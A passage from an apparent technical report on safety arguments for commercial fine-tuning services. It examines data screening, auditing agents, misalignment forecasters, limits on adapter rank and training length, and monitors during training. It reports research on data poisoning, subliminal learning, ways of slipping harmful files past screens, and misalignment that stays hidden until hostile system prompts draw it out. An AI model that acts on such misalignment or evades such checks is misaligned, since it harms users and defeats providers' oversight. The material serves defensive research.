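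The approved customers sent prompts to Sol, and OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning covered only o4-mini at the time. If Sol's weights were the ones OpenAI had tested, the test results applied directly to the model these customers used. Approval limited who could ask the model for help with an attack, which supports a misuse argument. However, Microsoft (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was generally available on its platform by 9 July, so a safety case that relied on the list of 20 customers would have needed rewriting within two weeks.

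If OpenAI had let those same 20 customers fine-tune Sol, they could have created 20 or more untested models, even though the customers would have been just as few and just as trustworthy. A safety case that refers to "approved customers" should therefore state whether they may prompt the model, train it or both, and whether anyone else can use the models they train.

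## Screening the training data

A provider that has approved a customer still knows little about what the customer's file will do to a model. By screening the file itself, the provider can add to its safety argument the premise that data which would make the model harmful never reach training.

This premise would cover both accidental and malicious harm, because screening doesn't depend on the customer's intent. It would be very useful to Developer C, which sells fine-tuning to anyone with an account. But it holds only if a file's danger is visible in the data and the screen checks for the right signs.

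### How a provider screens a file

Providers usually screen training data with a classifier that scores each example separately for several kinds of harmful content. When an example scores above the provider's threshold, the provider can delete it or refuse the whole job. The provider can also have staff read doubtful files before deciding.

Microsoft's system automatically checks the training data while importing the file. If the data fails the check, Microsoft refuses the fine-tuning job and does not charge the customer.

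A lower threshold stops more people who want a model that explains how to hurt someone, but it also turns away more honest customers. If a publisher trains an assistant on crime novels and the most violent passage scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the provider would accept the job at a threshold of 0.8 but reject it at 0.5.

Customers' complaints suggest that fine-tuning services are stricter than public moderation tools. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a GPT-4o training file that Microsoft rejected for violence, although OpenAI's public moderation tool did not flag it. (RAI stands for responsible AI.) A customer on OpenAI's own forum reported the same mismatch in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, and asked whether the service adds up risk across all the examples. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another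 thread there, a customer complained that the service blocked a dataset a month after they had prepared it. Nobody independent has examined these files, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

A provider has a good reason not to explain its rejections, since a detailed explanation would help people write files that score just under the threshold. But this means an outsider reviewing the developer's safety case can't judge the screen without the provider's own figures.

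Strict screening for violence and hate does not catch harms outside those categories, such as those in the insecure-code file or a file of wrong advice about car maintenance. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight harmful training files through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged no examples in most of them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all eight. Yet the same moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. One was a passage about how most people fear death without knowing what it is.

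Providers could add screening categories for insecure code and bad advice, which would stop the kinds of files researchers have already published. People have also deliberately evaded commercial screening, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Harm that no single example contains

A screen that judges training examples one at a time accepts any file whose examples all pass, so it can't block a harmful combination of individually acceptable examples. A better classifier can't remove this limit. The provider could stop such a combination only by rejecting examples that are harmless alone, which would also turn away honest customers who use them.

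Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies that caused emergent misalignment with individually innocuous examples: aesthetic preferences, scatological answers, and facts that together imply a persona. Jan Betley and other researchers tested the persona facts in a 2025 study.

In an invented example of persona facts, an assistant's training answers give it a home town, a favourite composer, a dog and a dislike of meat. Each detail fits many people, but only one notorious dictator fits them all. Suppose that before training the probability that he is the speaker is one in a million, and that each fact fits him but only one in ten of the other candidates. Each fact then multiplies his odds by ten, so the odds are even after six facts and 1,000 to 1 in his favour after nine. If fine-tuning strengthens whichever character best explains the answers, as Wang and colleagues believe, the model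 may acquire his opinions as well as these details. A classifier that reads each answer separately would have no reason to flag any of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that training data any provider would welcome can cause misalignment. They built two training files from the same chemistry questions in a public archive of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. One file paired each question with its most upvoted answer, and the other used the most downvoted answer. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with adapters on either file caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

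They give no rates alongside this finding, so the effect of the good answers could be slight. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw no misalignment in GPT-4o after training it on correct answers. Domingues and colleagues paired 12 of their 13 harmful files with control files that had the same questions but acceptable answers, and training on the controls barely changed any of their eight open-weight models.

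The difference might come from who wrote the answers. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the model had to change little to imitate them. Chemists on a forum write differently from an assistant and may be terse or impatient, so the model has to change more. This would fit Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that unusual data alone can cause misalignment, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it. If the suggestion is right, the risk depends on how much the customer's data differs from what the model would normally write. A firm that trains a model on its engineers' old support emails is using data that differs in this way, though no single email would look dangerous.

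How much harm a file does also depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues measured how far each harmful file shifted a model's behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. The average shift over the same 13 files was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect the shift for Qwen3.8-27B was so small because their adapters reached only part of its unusual architecture. A provider therefore can't rely on one danger score per file for all models, and a screen tuned on last year's model may be too lax or too strict for the new one.

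In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's traits even if the output seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Egler and colleagues reproduced it with number sequences. They generated the sequences with a model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code, then trained GPT-4.1 on them for ten epochs. The resulting model would answer harmful requests.

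Egler and colleagues say that subliminal learning may need both models to have the same architecture, but in this replication they list a version of GPT-4o as writing the numbers and GPT-4.1 as learning from them. The prompts, which demanded numbers and nothing else, may have caused some of the harmful behavior. When the researchers' automated auditor caught this job, it had often become suspicious of that wording and used it to draw out harmful answers. If the wording was the cause, a screen could look for it, but if the numbers were, a reader would find no sign of the problem in the file.

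An honest customer could accidentally cause subliminal learning by using an old fine-tuned model to write the training examples for a new one. The provider can reduce this risk by asking where the data came from, since no classifier can determine that from the text. Zhang and colleagues chose human-written chemistry answers for their experiments partly to avoid this problem.

Screening the training data reveals even less in reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies a grader instead of example answers. The insurer whose model learned to invent policy numbers would have uploaded ordinary insurance claims. The invented numbers appear only during training, when the model tries them and the grader rewards them. To catch this, the provider would have to examine the grader and read the highest-scoring answers.

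### Checking the file as a whole

A provider can avoid the limits of judging one example at a time by reviewing the whole file and considering its likely effect. Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent for this, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could view individual examples, request a summary of the whole file, put the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model, and run code. It could also run Qi and colleagues' test of 330 harmful requests, or a version adapted to what it had found in the file.

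The researchers had the agent audit the eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones 20 times each. The detection rate is the share of the 160 harmful-job audits that raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 100 harmless-job audits that did. The table shows the detection rate at two alarm settings.

| What the agent could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
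|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best result, 56.2%, requires a model that the provider has already trained. With only the training data, which is all a provider has before the job runs, the agent caught 23.1%. The data are still essential to the better result, because the agent uses them to decide what to ask. Several harmful models behaved well on ordinary questions and misbehaved only on questions that resembled their training data. The standard test alone therefore did poorly, which also matters for the tests providers run after training.

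The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. It comes from one alarm in 100 audits, which would be compatible with a true rate above 5% even if the audits were independent. They weren't, because the same five jobs were audited repeatedly, whereas a fine-tuning service handles thousands of kinds of file.

Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. A model trained on text in Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues counted the fine-tuning job as harmless because nobody had intended harm, but a provider worried about accidents would want to know about it. But the agent also mistook a dataset on proteins and disease for false medical information.

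An audit using the training data and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, which is little compared with the $120 average cost of a fine-tuning job in the study. When another agent reviewed ten audits of the same job and investigated further, it detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict misalignment before any training. They fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and tested for 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They counted a failure mode as having emerged if it became significantly more common and the increase was larger than the change harmless training data normally causes in that model.

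In their forecaster, an AI agent samples a file of 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns. Another model reads the report and rates how strongly and deliberately the data push towards each failure mode. A statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs and how often the untrained target model already shows it. The formula relies mostly on the file's highest rating across all failure modes, whichever one is being forecast. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a file that teaches one kind of bad behaviour tends to produce others too.

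Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on five more capable models and on datasets it had not learned from. Given one case in which a failure mode emerged and one in which it did not, the forecaster ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, so a provider can't screen training data well just by asking a chatbot whether a file looks safe.

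On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If its mistakes were split evenly between the two outcomes, it would wrongly flag about 30% of harmless cases. That is far too many if a provider refuses every flagged job, but the forecasts could still help it decide which jobs to examine first.

The researchers also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public training dataset that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter accepts. On multiple-choice questions, models trained on the cleaned file picked up less misalignment than models trained on the full one. But comparisons with removing the same number of examples at random gave mixed results, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the forecasts. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, measured misbehaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned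 file and by 0.13 after training on the full one, a difference within the margin of error.

A third approach reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find a "persona vector" for a trait such as cruelty. The developer records the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. To screen a training example, the provider compares the activity h for the customer's answer with the activity for the answer the base model would have given:

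d = (h(customer's answer) − h(base model's answer)) · v / ‖v‖

A large positive d means training on the example would probably push the model towards the trait. A high d can flag an example whose wording would pass a content filter.

The provider can also average d over a whole file, which can reveal a lean too small to detect in any one example. Suppose, for illustration, that d varies randomly between examples with a standard deviation of 1, and that every answer in a file of 6,000 leans 0.2 towards cruelty. The average has a standard error of 1/√6,000, or about 0.013, so a lean of 0.2 would be about 15 standard errors from zero.

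The method works only for traits whose direction the provider has already calculated. A single direction may not cover every kind of file, since Li and colleagues found that the misalignment direction from insecure code differed from the one from bad advice. Before relying on the method, a provider would have to measure its detection and false-alarm rates on real customers' files. Providers are well placed to do this because they have access to their own models' internals, which outside auditors usually lack.

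### What an alert is worth

Harmful jobs are probably rare, which makes even a good screen hard to use. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a year, 10 of them harmful, and its screen has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The screen catches 6 of the harmful jobs and misses 4. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs, so only 6 of its roughly 106 alerts are real.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

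πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of jobs that are harmful, d is now the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. When π is small, f matters most. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful instead of 10, the same screen would catch 60 of them among 159 alerts, so more than a third of its alerts would be real.

The next table applies the measured rates to the provider with 10 harmful jobs. The last row assumes that the forecaster's mistakes are evenly divided and that each job gets only one forecast. With 16 failure modes to forecast, the real number of alerts would be higher.

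| Screen | Harmful jobs caught, out of 10 | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent, training data only, 1% false alarms | 2.3 | 102 |
| Auditing agent, all tools, 1% false alarms | 5.6 | 106 |
| Auditing agent, all tools, 5% false alarms | 6.0 | 506 |
| Forecaster | 7.0 | 3,034 |

Raising the agent's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% produces 400 more alerts and catches, on average, less than half of one extra harmful job. The provider would do better to spend the money on investigating the 106 alerts it gets at the 1% rate. At two hours each, these would take one employee 212 hours, or a little over five working weeks, which a company that sells 10,000 jobs a year can afford. Refusing all 106 jobs automatically would be cheaper, but it would turn away about 100 honest customers, many of whom would post complaints like those on OpenAI's forum or take their data to an open model.

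The screen is useful for a claim about total harm, because it cuts the number of harmful models from ten to four. It gives little support to a claim that no customer can get weapon instructions, because the chance of catching all ten jobs is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A 95% chance of catching all ten would require a detection rate of about 99.5%, and the rates in published tests are far lower. Those tests also used harmful files that researchers already knew about, so the screen may well be worse at detecting new kinds of file.

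If two screens like the one in the example made independent mistakes, acting on an alarm from either would catch 84% of harmful jobs but raise about 207 alerts instead of 106. Real screens are unlikely to be that independent. Two classifiers that read the text would probably both pass the upvoted chemistry answers, so a provider gains more by pairing a screen that reads the text with one that measures the model's internal activity.

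## Limiting epochs, adapter rank and trainable parameters

Even a good screen will let through some files that make a model harmful, so a provider can also limit how far any file can change the model. Its safety argument then uses the premise that customers can change the model only a little, so its behaviour changes only a little. If that were true, Developer C would not need to know what its customers' files contain.

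The provider runs the training, so it can cap the number of epochs, the learning rate and the size of the adapter. An auditor can confirm the caps by reading the service's settings. But this doesn't establish that a small change to the weights produces a small change in behaviour, and researchers have found many cases in which it doesn't.

### What the limits restrict

A model keeps its weights in large matrices. A matrix W that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation leaves W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, which make up the adapter. The fine-tuned model then computes with

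W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor that someone sets before training. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, so the adapter has 2 × 4,096 × r trainable numbers.

| Method | Trainable numbers for this matrix | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 262,144 | 1.6% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

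The rank also limits the directions in which the adapter can change the matrix's output. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds α(a · x)b to the output. The input affects the size of this change, but the change is always along b. At rank 32, the adapter can change the output along any combination of 32 directions.

Capping the rank does not cap the size of the change to the weights. The formula multiplies BA by α/r, which is 2 when α = 64 and r = 32, but 256 when α = 256 and r = 1. (Some researchers divide α by √r instead, which makes the first factor about 11.) A provider that wants to limit the size of the change therefore has to limit α and the learning rate as well as the rank.

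Epochs are an equally loose measure. The number of weight updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. If a provider allows only one epoch, a customer with 600 examples can include each one nine times in the training file, which amounts to nine epochs. The customer can also run a second job on the model produced by the first. An effective cap would have to count updates across all of a customer's jobs on the same model.

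Customers usually choose settings such as the learning rate themselves, but Microsoft trains only an adapter, which already limits the number of parameters its customers can train. A provider may have set such a limit for reasons unrelated to safety, since Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that low-rank training is cheaper at scale.

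### One direction can be enough

In the notation used earlier, the closeness claim requires that h(W + Δ) ≤ h(W) + ε, where h is the rate of some harmful behaviour. Limits on training settings keep Δ small. But a small Δ guarantees a small rise in h only if h doesn't rise steeply in any direction that training can move the weights.

Suppose that moving a model's weights by one unit leaves the rate of harmful answers unchanged in most directions but raises it by 20 percentage points in one. If the provider limits customers to one unit, a fine-tuning job could raise the rate by anywhere from 0 to 20 points. Training moves the weights in a direction that quickly makes the customer's answers more probable, rather than in a random one. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind, which suggests that training on bad answers often moves the weights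 in the harmful direction.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. If that adapter were the size of the one in the table, it would have less than a millionth as many parameters as a 14-billion-parameter model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained one rank-1 adapter, with α = 256, on risky financial advice for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began. Rao and colleagues doubt other claims about emergent misalignment, including how easily a little good data reverses it.

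A fixed steering vector gives even less freedom than a rank-1 adapter because it adds the same numbers for every input, while the adapter's output varies with the input. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Dunefsky and Cohan that a single steering vector, made from one snippet of code, was enough to cause broad misalignment.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on insecure code, built a steering vector from the result, and added the vector to the original model, which then gave harmful responses in all 16 domains tested. The test questions were harmful requests, so at least part of this effect was the model losing its tendency to refuse. Drake and Eberstadt saw a weaker effect with ordinary questions. They took the direction associated with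 misalignment from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training, and 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size.

Customers of a closed model usually can't add steering vectors, because they have no access to its internal activity. But the steering experiments show how small a harmful change can be.

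Harmless training can also change a model a great deal. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 prompts about extreme sports with a reckless answer and a safety-conscious one. They trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, with identical settings. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, and the safe answers to rates below 0.5%.

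The researchers also measured how far training moved each model's internal activity along seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on safe answers moved it 72% as far as training on reckless ones, yet none of the model's answers were misaligned afterward, compared with 22.2% after the reckless training. A provider that limited this movement would have to block many harmless fine-tuning jobs to stop the harmful ones.

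### A lower rank is not reliably safer

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that misalignment rose as the adapter rank fell, the opposite of what the premise implies. They sampled 800 answers at each rank and counted the share that were both coherent and misaligned.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
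| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning on the same file produced about 0.3%. So on this model, a provider that allowed only the smallest adapters would have chosen the most dangerous setting.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing flawed code. They think training instead strengthens a malicious character that the model can already imitate, because that character sometimes writes such code. A larger adapter, or full fine-tuning, could learn the skill without strengthening the character. In support of this, the models wrote insecure code more often at the highest rank, though the results at intermediate ranks were noisy.

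Nghiem and colleagues found that misalignment increased with rank. They trained their four smaller models on three files covering insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophancy. On average, 7% of answers were misaligned at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. They ran each combination only once, so the individual figures are rough, but all four models were more misaligned at rank 128 than at rank 4. Even at the lowest rank, Mistral 7B gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

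The two studies' results may differ partly because of the data. When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model led to misaligned answers about 22% of the time. In their experiments, extra capacity protected the model only when the harm in the training answers was hidden in code, not when it was obvious, as in dangerous medical advice. Model size also matters, because insecure code had little effect on their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models at any rank.

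If this is right, a provider can't choose one safe rank for all files. A high rank might be best for a file of flawed code and a low one for a file of bad advice. The provider would have to recognise the problem in a file before it could set the limit, and if it could do that, it could refuse the file instead.

### How early misalignment appears

Limits on the length of training look more promising, because models change gradually as they train. Schreiber and Goldstein tested how early a provider would have to stop by fine-tuning GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. The open models had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, and each was trained with a rank-32 adapter for one epoch of 5,400 examples. This took 43 update steps with a batch size of 128.

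Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences. To complete one about what the speaker would do after a friend's betrayal, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would confront the friend with a gun. Another AI model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version. They trained nearly every model twice with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples, and called the misalignment consistent if it appeared both times.

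GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in Betley and colleagues' study, though less often. On that study's eight main questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the version trained on secure code. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were consistently misaligned, and three others were misaligned in one of two runs.

Larger models tended to be more affected, and the consistent cases were all models with more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation with size was 0.67, but it is based on only 13 models and depends heavily on the few largest. If the correlation holds, developers of the most capable closed models have more reason to worry, since those models are probably large.

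Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open models every few steps to find the last one that was not significantly misaligned. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the table shows the step at which that copy was saved and how much of the insecure-code skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of the skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
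| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that stopping early can prevent it.

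But a cap on epochs would not help, because all seven runs became misaligned within a single epoch, the lowest cap a provider can set in whole epochs. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe step was step 8, 19% of the way through the epoch, after about 1,000 examples.

A provider could cap the number of steps instead, but it would have to choose the number in advance. A cap of 36 would have allowed misalignment in six of the seven runs. A cap of 8 would have prevented it in all seven, but might also have kept some models from learning anything useful. In its first run, Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of the skill by step 12. Measuring the safe step once for each model wouldn't be enough, because Qwen3-235B's last safe step was 24 in one run and 12 in the other, with the same data and settings.

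The true safe steps may also be earlier than the table suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein called a step safe if their statistical test found no significant difference from the secure-code version, but there could still have been a difference. They also worked backwards from the end of training and took the latest copy that passed, so a misaligned copy could have passed by luck.

### A lower learning rate

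OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide checkpoints of GPT-4o from partway through the epoch, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the original, which slows learning without shortening training. The gap in alignment scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill it was trained on.

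This is the most encouraging result for a fixed limit, and a provider could easily apply it, but the researchers tried only one reduced rate, on one closed model and one file. They think a wider search might remove the misalignment entirely, but they are extrapolating from the open models. A gap of 0.56 points also remained. Whether that is small enough depends on the increase in harm, ε, that the developer's safety case allows, which might be very little if the case concerns rare but severe harm.

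In their search for a better learning-rate schedule, described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that in most experiments misalignment rose as the training loss (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the answers in its training file) fell. They tried rates that fell smoothly, fell and restarted, or went up and down in cycles, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest advantage they found shrank as they tested the models on more samples, which suggests that it was mostly chance. The experiments used only one model and one file, so they can't contradict the GPT-4o result, but they suggest that a gentler schedule often reduces misalignment only because the model learns less.

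### When learning and harm arrive together

Schreiber and Goldstein's models seem to learn first and become misaligned later, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models do both at once. One reason may be that the two teams measured learning differently. A model can reach nearly its full rate of insecure code within a few steps, and its misalignment can then grow while its loss keeps falling.

The data also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their study with reckless medical advice, and all 12 open models became misaligned. For 11 of them, the last safe step was between 1 and 4, after at most about 500 examples. The twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe step. By their last safe step, the 11 models had made on average only 39% of their eventual improvement in loss, and none had reached 90%.

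Schreiber and Goldstein point out that bad medical advice is close in subject to their test sentences, many of which concern harm and safety. The models may therefore have learned some of the misalignment directly from the training file, and this is hard to separate from learning the task. When they tested for untruthfulness instead, which they consider a less direct consequence of the training, only seven of the 12 models got worse. Stopping early prevented this in four of the seven while keeping at least 90% of the improvement in loss.

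For a provider, it makes little difference whether the harm came directly from the medical file or spread from it. Only a limit of one step would have kept all 11 of those models safe, and no limit would have worked for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Few customers would pay for a single step of training. Even the strictest limit based on insecure code, eight steps, would have stopped training too late for all 12 models.

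### Stopping when a test shows a change

A provider can save copies of the model during training, test each one, and stop when the tests show a change, rather than choosing the stopping point in advance. If the previous copy was still safe, the provider can give it to the customer.

Customers can't easily stop fine-tuning before misalignment appears. OpenAI and Microsoft save a usable copy of the model only at the end of each epoch, which is too late if misalignment appears during the first. Schreiber and Goldstein considered splitting their training file into parts and running one job after another, but found this impractical because small parts had no measurable effect and large ones went past the point where the model changed. They ask providers to offer copies from partway through training and to monitor automatically for shifts in alignment. Providers run the training, so they could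 save a copy at any step.

Testing every copy by asking it questions and having another model score the answers takes a lot of compute, so Nghiem and colleagues developed a check that takes less. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its internal activity had moved along the seven traits. They used a formula fitted to earlier training runs to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction was above 6%.

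They tested the monitor on 468 copies of the four models, trained on three files that were new to the monitor. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous copies (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from jobs that later became dangerous. A similar monitor that used only the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous copies, so a provider that watches only the usual training figures would miss many of them.

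The monitor rarely gives advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The provider would usually have to return to an earlier checkpoint, so it needs to save checkpoints often.

The monitor is also less reliable outside the conditions it was fitted to. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor fitted to the smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous copy. Refitting it with data from that model cut the miss rate to 16%. The monitor also raised no alarms when training started from a model that was already misaligned, and refitting didn't make it reliable there. This is a serious gap for a service that lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned.

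Other warning signs from inside the model may be less useful. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that the direction of the adapter's weights changed sharply as their model became misaligned, which would make a convenient signal to stop training. Rao and colleagues saw a sharp change in direction in their first round of training, but not when they retrained the same model on good and then bad advice. They concluded that such changes do not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

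### Early-stopped models under adversarial prompts

A model that passes the tests when training stops may still have learned something harmful that the tests missed. Schreiber and Goldstein checked for this by giving their early-stopped models hostile system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Some told the model to be malicious or evil, and others asked for insecure or secure code. They compared each early-stopped model with the fully trained one and with a version trained on secure code.

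With the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version, so stopping early removed most of the increase over the secure-code version. With the prompts about code, the secure-code version did worse than the early-stopped one, with 60% to 64% of its answers misaligned against 36% to 45%, so some of the misalignment apparently came from fine-tuning in general.

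The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment without a hostile prompt, but with hostile prompts it gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. That is close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and about twice the secure-code version's 21% to 27%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early prevented misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hid it in Qwen3-235B.

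When told to be evil, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much worse than the one trained on secure code. Every version received the same instructions, so they don't explain the difference. Ordinary customers may not write such prompts, but a harmless note about preparing a class can also bring out hidden misalignment, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' models. A provider that stops training when its tests fail therefore has to include prompts like these in the tests, or it may only be choosing the last model whose misalignment the tests miss.

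### Useful learning and safe limits

Customers buy fine-tuning to change how a model behaves, so every limit on that change also limits what they get. The trade-off is worst for honest customers with good data, because their data is harmless. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, training on safety-conscious answers caused almost no misalignment, while training on reckless answers at the same settings caused a lot. Under a strict cap, a customer with safety-conscious answers would have lost some of the learning they paid for, and the cap would have prevented almost no misalignment.

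Limits also do little against a customer who wants a harmful model. Schreiber and Goldstein count it as a success that GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its skill at the lower learning rate, but the skill was writing insecure code without telling the user. A customer who wanted a model that plants security holes would still have got one. A model that writes flawed code only when asked for code is less misaligned than one that also threatens people, but its code still does harm.

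A handful of examples was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour. A limit that lets an honest customer's file of 50 to 100 examples have any effect will therefore probably also let an attack of that size remove a model's refusals.

Developer C could still use such limits to support its alignment argument. A low learning rate and frequent tests during training would probably make accidental misalignment rarer or milder. But the evidence for the learning rate comes from one closed model and one file, and the evidence for the tests comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters or relies on stopping points chosen after the fact. C would need to repeat these experiments on its own model, with files like those its customers upload, before it could say how much the limits raise its confidence in the closeness claim.

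## Safeguards the provider adds to the training run

A cap on training settings limits good and bad changes to a model alike. A provider can instead change the training procedure so that the model learns the customer's task and otherwise stays as it was. Developer C's safety argument would then use the premise that the provider's training procedure preserves the model's general behaviour, whatever data a customer supplies.

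To defend this premise, C needs a method that works even if no one understands what is wrong with a customer's file. Someone must also have tested the method on models roughly as capable as C's. Finally, the method must remove misbehaviour rather than confine it to prompts that testers don't try.

### Four ways to hold a model in place

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared methods that a provider could build into a fine-tuning service in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on each of four files: Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security. They asked each trained model 24 open-ended questions to measure emergent misalignment, and 30 questions on the file's subject to measure how well it had learned the file. A good method leaves few bad answers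 to the general questions but many on the file's subject, which show that the model still learned from the file. This matters because the same method would apply to honest customers, who pay for training that works.

**Output penalty.** To the ordinary training loss, L, the researchers added a term for drifting away from the original model:

total loss = L + λ · D(fine-tuned model, original model)

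D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each word of a training example, D compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next word. It is zero where they agree, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. With adapter training, this takes little extra memory, because the provider can run the original model by switching the adapter off.

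**Feature penalty.** LDIFS adds a similar term for internal activity, the squared distance between the two models' activity on the same text, measured at every fifth layer.

SafeLoRA modifies the adapter after training. The provider subtracts the pre-trained model's weights from those of the finished assistant to find the directions in which alignment training moved each weight matrix. It then projects the adapter's change to each matrix onto those directions, and uses the projected change if it points in a very different direction from the original.

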